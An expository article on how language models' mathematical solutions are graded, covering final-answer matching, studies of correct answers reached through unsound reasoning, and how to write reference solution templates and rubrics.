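# Grading Mathematical Reasoning Against Reference Solution Templates

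## What final-answer grading checks

Most tests of mathematical ability for large language models score only the final answer. In this method, called final-answer matching, a program extracts the last result from the model's written solution and marks the solution right if that result agrees with the answer stored with the problem. The earlier steps don't affect the mark, so a solution that reaches the right answer by a bad argument scores the same as one that reaches it by a good argument. One proposed remedy is to also store a template of what a correct solution to that problem has to establish, so that a grader can check the steps against it.

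### From problem to score

*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure for a platform of the same name, which runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. One problem, from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is to compute the sum of the positive divisors of 9! that end in 1. The problem goes through six stages.

1. The evaluators copy the problem and its answer from the competition, check the text by hand for errors, and store the two separately. The stored answer here is 103.
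2. The model receives the problem with an instruction to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that frames a result. It then writes a solution. A good one might factorise 9! as 2⁷·3⁴·5·7, observe that a divisor ending in 1 contains neither 2 nor 5, list the ten divisors made of 3s and 7s alone, and find that 1, 21 and 81 end in 1. Their sum is 103.
3. A program finds the box and copies its contents. The rest of the solution drops out at this point.
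4. The program puts the copied text into a standard form. MathArena's first parser turned it into an expression in SymPy, a software library for symbolic algebra, and could handle fractions, lists and roots.
5. SymPy tests whether the expression equals the stored answer. The solution scores 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
6. The evaluators average these marks over all problems, and usually over several attempts at each (four at MathArena). The average is the model's accuracy.

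Answer matching catches many bad solutions, because most mistakes change the result. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a results page from a benchmarking company, includes one such case, in which a model has to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrites the sum as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°, then gives the sum of the three squared cotangents as 8, supporting this with calculator values of 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. Those values add up to 8.998. The true sum is 9 and the answer is 12, so the boxed 11 scores zero. If the model had added correctly, it would have boxed 12 and received full marks, even though three rounded decimals do not prove that the sum is exactly 9.

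### The main benchmarks and their scores

Three collections of problems made final-answer grading standard. GSM8K, from 2021, contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. MATH, from the same year, contains high-school competition problems whose answers are numbers or short expressions, and many evaluators use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, with two versions of fifteen questions each. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes it easy for a machine to grade.

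The best models now score close to the maximum on all three. In 2025, Balunović and colleagues already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that scores had little room left to improve. On MATH-500, Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* ranks GPT-5 first with 99.4%. Vals AI measured 96.0% for GPT-5 and ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%. The 3.4 points between the two GPT-5 scores equal the gap between first and seventeenth place on Vals AI's list. Differences in prompt, model settings or parser could all produce a gap of that size.

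The top score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) is 98.13%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved in April 2026. In June 2026, Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 on MathArena's edition of the 2026 contest. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two kinds of saturation that people often conflate. Ceiling saturation occurs when the best two or three models score around 95% or higher. Discriminative saturation occurs when most models score above 90% and the test no longer separates good models from mediocre ones. By these definitions, AIME has reached ceiling saturation but not discriminative saturation, since only 27 of the 96 models on Vals AI's list score above 90%, although many of the others are old.

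Vals AI has stopped running both tests on new models, and MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks, so these leaderboards have no entries for the strongest models of late 2026. Answer-only scores for those models come from harder material. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes ArXivMath, a monthly set of questions from recent research papers, each with a single final answer. For 25 of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, an earlier paper had described the answer as unknown. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on that edition. On the October edition, it scored 90.4%, Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.8%.

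These results are remarkable, and random guessing cannot explain them, because a blind guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right. They show that the models find the right answers. However high they are, final-answer scores don't measure how good the written arguments are.

### Why the method spread

Answer-only problems are easy to grade and easy to collect in bulk from textbooks, contests and research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that one edition of ArXivMath takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Proofs are far more expensive. For the 2025 proof contests, Balunović and colleagues had experts write a marking scheme for each problem and two judges grade every solution independently.

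The same efficiency made answer matching attractive for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the attempts whose answers match. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, say the method appeals because the reward takes little compute, needs no human annotators and is reputed to be hard to game. A training run can require millions of these marks, more than any panel of mathematicians could supply.

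Another advantage is that a fixed parser gives the same text the same mark every time, although the text a model writes varies from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choice of words. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. The variation was largest on the smallest tests. A year's AIME has only thirty questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Averaging over ten or more runs removed much of the variation.

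A rule-based checker can also reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. For example, a program that compares strings will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists rejections caused by differences as small as a space in "2 x" or a missing plus sign before an infinity symbol. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the stored answer.

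Judge models, which are language models that mark solutions, handle such variation better. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on answers that people had already labelled right or wrong. A common rule-based checker agreed with the labels on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions, while the best judge model agreed on 97.6% and 94.0%. MathArena replaced its SymPy parser with a judge model in August 2026, and in tests on earlier editions of ArXivMath the new judge agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. This nearly solves the problem of form, but the judge still compares only final answers and does not assess the working.

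### Sound reasoning and false positives

Comparing final answers can miss invalid reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator gets 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the threes in 13/39 the same way gives 1/9, but 13/39 equals 1/3.

If the numerator has digits a and b and the denominator has digits b and c, striking out b gives the right value when (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which simplifies to c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64 both sides equal 60, but for 13/39 the left side is 108 and the right side is 30. Apart from trivial cases such as 22/22, exactly four fractions satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The striking-out rule would get a perfect score on a benchmark made of those four problems.

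Reasoning is sound when each written step follows from the givens or from earlier steps, and the steps together suffice for the answer. A false positive is a solution with the correct final answer and unsound reasoning. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 is a false positive. The same method applied to 13/39 gives 1/9, which answer matching rejects because the correct answer is 1/3.

"False positive" can be ambiguous, because work on answer checkers often uses it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that the label depends on what the designer wants to reward. The striking-out solution deserves its mark if the target is a correct answer, but the mark is an error if the target is valid reasoning, even though the checker worked as its programmers intended.

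There are two good reasons to want the second target. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that answer-only scoring conflicts with mathematical practice, which rejects a result that rests on faulty reasoning even when the number is right. And, as 13/39 shows, a correct answer is evidence of how a solver will do on the next problem only if the method behind it carries over. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) describes frequent shortcuts and "chance correctness" among models with otherwise strong answer accuracy on its structural reasoning problems.

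An inelegant method can be sound. Enumeration is a valid argument when it covers every case, as in the list of ten divisors above, although Balunović and colleagues worry that models may reach correct answers through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration instead of genuine reasoning. Enumeration becomes unsound when a solver tries a few cases, notices a pattern and states the general result as if the cases had proved it.

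Soundness also differs from completeness, the degree to which a solution spells out its steps. A solution to the divisor problem could omit the list of ten candidates, say that only 1, 21 and 81 qualify among the products of 3s and 7s, and still be sound, since a reader can fill in the routine check. Another solution could write out every line of a long calculation and be unsound because it divides by zero partway through. The bare answer "103" contains no false step, but it fails the definition of sound reasoning because it includes nothing that suffices for the answer. A grader may still want to record it separately from a solution with a definite mistake.

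A third property, whether the written steps caused the answer, is harder to observe. A model might recall an answer from its training data and then write a plausible derivation for it. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the faithfulness of generated reasoning as uncertain. In one of their examples, a word problem about two daughters planting flowers, the solution correctly derives that each daughter planted 10/2 = 5 flowers but gives the final answer as 6. Answer matching marks this solution wrong, as its rule requires. When the steps and answer agree, however, a reader can't tell from the text which came first. A grader can judge whether the written argument holds, but this doesn't examine the model's internal computation.

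### What a reference template adds

To judge the argument, a grader needs something to compare it with. A reference template is a problem-specific record of what a correct solution must establish. Researchers use different names for it. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call it a "minimal reasoning skeleton", a short list of intermediate assertions that are necessary for the solution and together sufficient to derive the answer. Others write of milestones (intermediate results that a grader can check one at a time), rubrics (lists of items that each carry points) or derivations (chains of equations).

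A template is also different from a reference solution, which is one complete worked solution stored with the problem. Zheng and colleagues supply both for each of their 150 problems, along with the final answer. Their templates have between 2 and 10 steps, averaging 4.65. A model may write a much longer solution in its own words as long as it makes the same assertions.

The stored answer for 16/64 is 1/4. A reference solution might divide the numerator and denominator by 16. The template could require only that the solution divide both by common factors until none remains. A solution that halves both numbers four times, passing through 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8, takes different steps from the reference solution but still meets that requirement. Striking out the sixes does not meet it, because 6 is not a factor of either number.

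## How often a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning

Measuring how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning requires reading the solutions, because many different mixtures of sound and unsound work can produce the same accuracy. Researchers who have done this, sometimes with a judge model, report that 8% to more than 70% of correct answers came from unsound solutions. Much of that range comes from differences in which problems they chose and which flaws they counted.

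### Why accuracy does not determine soundness

Suppose that a share s of a model's attempts are sound. By definition, all of these end in the right answer. The other attempts are unsound, and each has some chance g of ending in the right answer anyway. The model's accuracy A is then

A = s + (1 − s)g

A leaderboard reports a model's accuracy, A, but not s, the share of problems it solves with sound reasoning, or g, the chance that it reaches the correct answer when its reasoning is faulty. Since A = s + (1 − s)g, A alone doesn't determine s. Final-answer matching gives a score of 55% to both a model with s = 0.5 and g = 0.1 and a model with s = 0.1 and g = 0.5, although the first reasons soundly five times as often. If g is unknown, an accuracy of 55% implies only that s is between 0 and 0.55.

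The false positive rate is the unsound share of the correct answers:

F = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

The rate is 9% for the first model and 82% for the second. It also depends heavily on s when g stays fixed. With g = 0.1, it is about 1% for a model that reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts and 47% for one that does so on 10%. Unsound attempts are equally likely to reach the correct answer in both cases, but the second model makes many more of them and far fewer sound ones. False positives should therefore make up the largest share of correct answers on the problems that are hardest for a model.

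Anyone who knew g could solve for s. Unsound attempts are rarely blind guesses, so setting g to 0.001, the chance that a blind guess on the AIME is correct, would underestimate it and make accuracy and soundness seem almost equal. A solver may check a few small cases and trust the pattern, assume a symmetry that happens to hold, or make two errors that cancel. Solvers whose argument is complete except for one gap usually reach the right answer. The value of g therefore depends on the problem, the solver and how strictly the reader defines soundness.

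### Inspections from 2022 to 2024

An early count comes from Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva models. They drew 100 questions from MATH, twenty at each of its five difficulty levels, and checked the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's solutions by hand. The false positive rate was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average was 8%, weighted by how often the model answered correctly at each level. Each level's rate is based on at most twenty solutions, so a single solution changes it by five points or more. Still, the high rate at level 5 fits the formula, and the average is low partly because most of the model's correct answers were to easier questions.

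In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) found much higher rates on 270 problems adapted from a book on high-school competitions. They assigned each problem at random to one of four models, read the solution and marked the first wrong step, if there was one. They counted only objective mistakes, such as an arithmetic error or a misread question. GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct final answer to 56.7% of its problems but a fully correct solution to only 22.4%. For PaLM 2 Medium, the figures were 19.1% and 1.5% (a single solution). Converting the percentages for all four models back into counts gives 111 correct answers, of which 32 had fully correct solutions, a false positive rate of 71%.

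The form of the answers helps explain this. Mao and colleagues rewrote proof problems as questions so that a program could check the answers. "Prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for n > 1" became a question about how many integers from 1 to 99 make the expression prime (the answer is 1). A proof that an equation has no positive integer solutions became a request to find them all. Answers like "1" and "none" are easy to guess without an argument. A program that always gave the most common answer of the relevant type would score 33.0% on the whole collection. GPT-4 Turbo's two percentages imply g = (0.567 − 0.224)/(1 − 0.224), or about 0.44, so its unsound attempts reached the correct answer somewhat more often than that program would.

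In a second run, the prompt also listed the theorems and problem-specific hints that Mao and colleagues had written for each problem. GPT-4's share of fully correct solutions nearly doubled, from 17.6% to 33.8%, but its final-answer accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. A leaderboard that scored only final answers would therefore have shown a small decline.

Reading solutions by hand limits the size of such studies. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, instead trained a model to estimate how likely each step is to be valid, and scored every solution by its lowest-rated step. They sampled 100 solutions per MATH problem from each of ten open models and called a correct answer a false positive if its solution scored below 0.25. False positive rates ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%. The least accurate models had the highest rates, but above roughly 15%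 accuracy, the rate was only loosely related to accuracy. WizardMath-70B and WizardMath-7B-V1.1 had almost the same rate (16.5% and 16.7%) despite accuracies of 18.7% and 31.0%, while Abel-7B-002 had a rate of 22.8% at 30.0% accuracy.

Xia and colleagues also checked two models by hand and got 29.2% and 28.3%, compared with 29.8% and 31.3% from their evaluator. But they had used the same hand checks to help choose the 0.25 threshold, so the close agreement is weaker support for the evaluator than it looks.

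### Models trained to reason at length

The models in these three studies are old, and most of them wrote short solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models that learned to write long chains of reasoning through training that rewarded correct answers. Graduate students with competition experience marked the models' solutions while consulting the official solutions, and different people reviewed each mark in three rounds.

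The models got the right answer to 117 of the 146 problems that asked for one. The annotators judged 58 of those 117 solutions sound, which makes the false positive rate 50.4%. Solutions were sound for 30 of 52 correct answers to problems from an online olympiad forum, and for 28 of 52 from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad. The models got the right answer to 13 of 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but none of those solutions was sound.

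Guo and colleagues counted a whole solution as unsound if any step was faulty. On the forum problems, accuracy was 92.9% and soundness 53.6%, so the formula gives a g of about 0.85. Guessing alone would not get 85% of olympiad answers right. Many of the unsound solutions were probably good arguments with a gap, or relied on a method that works well in practice but proves nothing, such as extending a pattern from small cases. The 50% figure is good evidence that these models often fell short of a rigorous standard, but it doesn't show that half of their correct answers were luck.

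### Many attempts at one problem

Luck matters more when a model gets several attempts. Researchers often report pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts has the right answer. The measure is meant to show what a model could achieve if something could pick out its best attempt. Suppose a model never reasons soundly on some problem, but each attempt independently has probability g of reaching the right answer by luck. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is then 1 − (1 − g)^N. With g = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, 15% for 16 and 92% for 256.

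Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the attempts, is less exposed to this effect because an answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts seldom wins. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred voting partly for this reason. Their 62-billion-parameter model had a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH, against 43.4% with voting. For problems where the vote failed and only one attempt had the right answer, they estimated that 30% of those attempts were false positives. They estimated that pass@256 would be above 68% without false positives.

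Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether better ways of using many attempts would eliminate false positives. They generated up to 256 attempts per problem with general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A separate scoring model then picked the best attempt, weighted the votes or guided a search step by step. Accuracy rose with more attempts under every method, but a gap remained between automatic and human marks. The false positive rate was higher on harder benchmarks, as it was for Minerva.

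The gap was largest for pass@N. Under automatic marking, pass@N was far higher than the accuracy the scoring model achieved by choosing one attempt, which suggested that a better chooser could improve accuracy a lot. Much of this apparent room for improvement disappeared when people read the solutions, because even a perfect chooser can't select a sound solution that the model never wrote.

Larger models did not always produce fewer false positives. On AIME problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher false-positive rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model because Llama skipped steps and made logical errors more often. For a problem about the ratio of two large sums over pairs of subsets, one Llama solution describes a calculation in each of seven headed steps, carries out none of them, and then gives the correct answer, 245.

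Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on answer-only rewards and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@1024 (the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts) was 57.9%. This fell to 26.7% when a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had to accept the reasoning in at least one correct attempt. So for more than half of the problems that counted as solved, the judge accepted none of the correct-answer solutions.

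The judge agreed well with human annotators, but even a low error rate matters when it grades many attempts at the same problem. If a problem has hundreds of flawed solutions with the right answer, a judge that wrongly accepts one in a hundred will probably accept at least one of them. The 26.7% could therefore still be too high for such problems, although wrongly rejecting valid solutions would lower the figure.

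### How unsound solutions reach the right answer

Mang and colleagues also examined how these solutions go wrong. They used a model to propose categories, then had four annotators review their Qwen model's solutions to problems from four benchmarks, and settled on six kinds of false positive.

| Kind | Typical case | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The solver divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
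| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to produce the right number, as in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The solver tests a few cases and asserts the general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After invalid or disconnected steps, the correct expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The solver assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest case is indeed equilateral | 18 |
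| Outcome irrelevance | The solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

One solution can have several labels. In one case, the annotators found a miracle step, an overgeneralization and an irrelevant error. The task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. After trying two pairs that failed, the model wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the case n = 1 and concluded that the pair was valid for every n. Later it miscalculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which did not affect the answer.

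A faulty solution can reach the correct answer through an elaborate coincidence. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find its starting point. The model counted each reversed operation as a whole round, so it reversed only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and a second sends it back to (x, y), so any even number of rounds leaves the point where it started. If the problem had used five rounds, reversing two would have given a wrong answer.

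The format of the answer can also hide a mistake. Contest problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms, so that the answer is an integer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, the true probability is 7/22 and a faulty argument gives 9/20, but the faulty argument still produces the correct answer because both fractions give 29.

To investigate where the correct results in miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could answer without writing any reasoning. They made it state only a final answer and collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the text grows. The candidates included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

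A hit in this test means only that the correct answer was among 64 candidates, a much weaker result than producing it reliably. But 64 random integers from the AIME's range would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time, so the model could clearly reach some answers without working them out on the page. Mang and colleagues think that memorised answers from the training data contribute significantly. They reject easy problems as an explanation because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt with full reasoning. They concede that the link between miracle steps and memorisation is only a correlation.

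Some of their data seem to fit a model that has inferred what sort of number the answer should be better than one that remembers it. For an AIME question whose answer is 540, they list thirteen of the candidates, and eleven of these are multiples of 12. Three of the eleven, 1,080, 1,200 and 1,440, are too large to be AIME answers. A more direct test of memorisation is to change the numbers in a problem and see whether accuracy falls. Lewkowycz and colleagues tried this with twenty problems that Minerva had answered correctly. Minerva did no clearly better on the original versions, which suggests little memorisation in that older model. The same test on problems with miracle steps would help to distinguish the two explanations.

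### Stronger and newer models

To find out whether the best models of 2025 had the same weakness, Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27 (30%), Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini's in 12 of 25 (48%).

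These rates can't be generalized to an ordinary benchmark, because the selection rule picked questions that are hard to solve properly but possible to answer correctly without sound reasoning. False positives should be most common on such questions. The samples are also small. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. The results still show that the best models of the time produced false positives, and that GPT-5 probably did so less often than o4-mini on questions like these.

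*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) provides indirect evidence for the models of 2026. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on the benchmark's 200 undergraduate proof problems and 48.9% on its 45 proof problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Both scores are well below its results on the answer-only Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The gap is not a false positive rate, because the problems in the two tests differ in subject and difficulty, and Kong and colleagues removed questions that a model could pass with an answer alone.

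The marks also come from an automatic verifier, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. On 94 proofs that the verifier had not trained on, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. If these rates held for the whole benchmark, a score of 64.5% would correspond to about 77% valid proofs. The low scores are therefore partly due to the verifier rejecting valid proofs, but even after this correction GPT-5.5 would fail to prove nearly a quarter of the undergraduate problems on a given attempt.

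Kong and colleagues provide one direct measurement of right answers with wrong reasons, although the models judged proofs instead of solving problems. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' account of the error. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked adequate grounds. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, the share was about a fifth. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model can easily choose the right one by accident.

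The formula gives a rough estimate of how many false positives the very high scores of late 2026 could include. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on the August questions from ArXivMath. If its unsound attempts reached the correct answer 10% of the time (g = 10%), fewer than 1% of its correct answers would be false positives. That share would be about 3% if g were 44%, as for GPT-4 Turbo on CHAMP, and about 20% if g were 85%, as Guo and colleagues' strict marking implies for olympiad forum problems. These values of g are invented or come from other models, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it suggests that, for the best models on such questions, lucky guesses are now a minor concern, while gaps in otherwise good arguments could still be common.

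### Which flaws should count

One reasonable objection to these counts is that a question asking only for a number doesn't ask for a proof. AIME contestants hand in only their answers, so checking small cases, trusting the pattern and moving on is a good use of their time. On this view, a reader who marks a model down for doing the same is applying a standard that wasn't part of the task.

The objection that the models were not asked for proofs has some force against the strictest counts. Guo and colleagues asked only for complete reasoning steps, but their annotators treated pattern-spotting without a general argument as an error. This difference may partly explain the result for the IMO problems, which require full proofs in the contest. The objection is much weaker against Mao and colleagues, because they counted only objective mistakes, such as false calculations, which are errors whether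 or not anyone asked for a proof. They still found such mistakes in the reasoning behind most of the correct answers.

Some solutions fall between these cases because they leave out part of what the question asks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the solver has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for all x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the polynomial equals 1, −1 and 1 at the points 0, ½ and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. The model checked that this polynomial meets the condition, which shows that 17 is possible, but it gave 17 as the maximum without showing that a larger value is impossible.

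The missing part is short. If f is the polynomial, then a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½), so |a| is at most 8. Similarly, b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1), so |b| is also at most 8. Since c = f(0), |c| is at most 1, and the total can't exceed 17. The question asks only for a number, but calling that number the largest is a claim about every allowed polynomial, and the model's solution supports it for just one.

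The studies drew the line in different places, which makes their rates hard to compare.

| Study | Models | Problems | What counted as a flaw | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B | MATH | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% (30% at the hardest level) |
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, PaLM 2 Medium | Adapted competition problems | Objective mistakes only | 71% |
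| Xia and colleagues | Ten open models | MATH | A step that the evaluator model scored as invalid | 16.5% to 40.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Olympiad problems | Any step that does not follow | 50.4% |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 and three others | 32 questions selected for false positives | Any of six kinds | 14% to 48% |

A single set of labels shows the effect of the definition most clearly. Mang and colleagues' six kinds total 131 labels. A lenient reader would drop the 49 for unchecked preconditions that did no harm or errors that did not affect the answer, leaving 82. A reader who accepts the objection about proofs would also drop the overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions, leaving 43 coincidences and miracle steps, a third of the original number. Since a solution can have several labels, the number of false positives would not necessarily shrink in the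 same proportion.

Lenient graders can also accept a habit that causes errors on other problems. Dividing by x without checking for zero is harmless when the solution is x = 2 and the problem rules out zero, but doing the same with x² = 2x loses the solution x = 0.

Even a clear rule can be hard to apply. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Yet one of their examples of a false positive is a solution that gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, although the question needed only the integer part, which is 3 in both cases. Long solutions often contain mistakes that the model notices and repairs, and Mang and colleagues told their judge model not to count these.

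Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable errors, which need only a small correction or a little more justification. This distinction could make counts of correct answers with faulty reasoning more consistent. Their experts read each proof to the end and record both kinds of error, because the first error is often a slip and a fatal one may come much later.

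## Writing a reference template

Writing a reference template means deciding what counts as an item, how much each item covers, whether to record the items' order and dependencies, whether to name methods or only results, how many solution routes to include, and who checks the finished template.

These choices differ across three forms of template. Zheng and colleagues use minimal skeletons in ReasoningMath-Plus, their benchmark of 150 problems. *MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides milestones for 800 problems, mainly to test groups of language models that solve problems together. Point-bearing rubrics come from mathematics contests. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains how to write them for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where one person, the problem captain, is responsible for marking each problem.

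| | Skeleton (Zheng and colleagues) | Milestones (Wang, Ma and colleagues) | Rubric (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A necessary intermediate assertion | Conditions, a rule and a conclusion | A milestone or a mistake, with points |
| Number of items | 2 to 10 | 1 to 20 | Enough for most ordinary papers |
| Order | A short sequence | An ordered sequence | The author states how items combine |
| Routes | One skeleton per problem | Several for 63 of the 800 problems | A separate rubric for each class of approach |
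| Check | Other people solve the problem again | Blind review in pairs, then arbitration | A trial on contestants' papers |

### What counts as an item

A skeleton item is a statement that is either true or false. A milestone in MAMath-Bench is more detailed and lists the conditions a step needs, the rule or theorem it applies, and the conclusion it reaches. A step that divides by x, for example, needs x to be nonzero. Mang and colleagues' annotators labelled unchecked preconditions more often than any other flaw, so writing these conditions down is clearly useful.

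Rubrics can also list mistakes, as well as correct work that earns no points. One USEMO problem asks for all n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. In the rubric Chen prints, the correct list of values earns 0 points, although final-answer matching would grade only that list. Proving that one factor in a standard factorisation is a square earns 2 of the 7 points. An otherwise complete solution loses a point if it doesn't mention that the listed values work.

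In any of these forms, a grader needs items that a solution can get right or wrong. The example skeleton that Zheng and colleagues print mostly fails this test. The problem gives the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 and asks for the highest-scoring expression that equals 6. Each addition or subtraction earns 1 point, each multiplication or division earns 2, and reaching 6 earns another 6. The skeleton has four steps:

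1. Treat the task as a choice of operations, each with a score.
2. Give priority to multiplication and division, as long as the result is 6.
3. Enumerate or derive combinations of operations and select the best valid one.
4. Verify that the final expression is correct and achieves the maximum score.

The first three steps are mostly strategies, so a solver could state all three, give a poor expression and still appear to match most of the skeleton. A solver who found the best expression by insight might mention none of them. The fourth step can be checked in principle, but it doesn't include the maximum score or a reason why nothing scores higher.

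This causes a problem even in the printed example, where the reference answer is wrong. The reference solution gives (78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13) + (91 − 1) ÷ 30, which scores 14, as the maximum. But 1 ÷ (91 × 13 ÷ 78 − 30 ÷ 2) also equals 6, since the bracket is 15⅙ − 15 = ⅙. It uses each number once, with four multiplications or divisions and one subtraction, so it scores 15. The printed rules don't forbid fractions.

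A skeleton made of assertions could look like this:

1. Six numbers, each used at most once, allow at most five operations, so no score exceeds 16.
2. A score of 16 is impossible. It would require five multiplications or divisions, and 91 is the only number divisible by 7, so nothing could cancel its factor of 7.
3. Some expression equal to 6 scores 15.

A grader can check each of these against a solution. Writing them also tests the reference, because an author who tried to justify "no expression scores more than 14" would have found no valid argument. It is unclear from one example how many of the other 149 skeletons have the same weakness, but Zheng and colleagues chose this one to illustrate their format.

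### How much each item covers

An item that combines several claims is hard to grade when a solution meets only some of them. The annotation handbook for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on travel planning and academic writing, therefore required every rubric item to be a single assertion that a grader could verify independently, with an explicit criterion for passing. The same rule makes sense in mathematics. The third step of the printed skeleton above would break this rule because the solver must enumerate, calculate and select.

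Finer items help a grader locate an error and credit an incomplete solution, but they are also more likely to require details that a good solution can leave out. They can also affect difficulty ratings. In MAMath-Bench, easy problems have 1 to 3 milestones, medium ones 4 to 6 and hard ones 6 to 20. The benchmark assigns these levels partly by the length of the reasoning chain, so an annotator who splits steps more finely could make a problem look harder. Zheng and colleagues' scoring formula deducts marks when a solution's number of steps differs from the reference number, so splitting the reference more finely can also change a solution's score.

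Chen advises against trying to cover every case in a rubric. The rubric should settle the marks for most normal papers, and the problem captain can decide the strange ones. A short rubric is fine for problems that are nearly all-or-nothing.

Many small items also encourage people to collect points without solving the problem. *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024) gives an example from the 2018 International Mathematical Olympiad, where students earned a point for showing that no number in a certain sequence could be zero. A coach who learns this will tell students to look for similar easy points. Chen, who writes online as vEnhance, prefers rubrics in which the points for partial results add up to much less than the points for a solution. If a problem has two halves, each half alone might earn 2 points, and both together 7.

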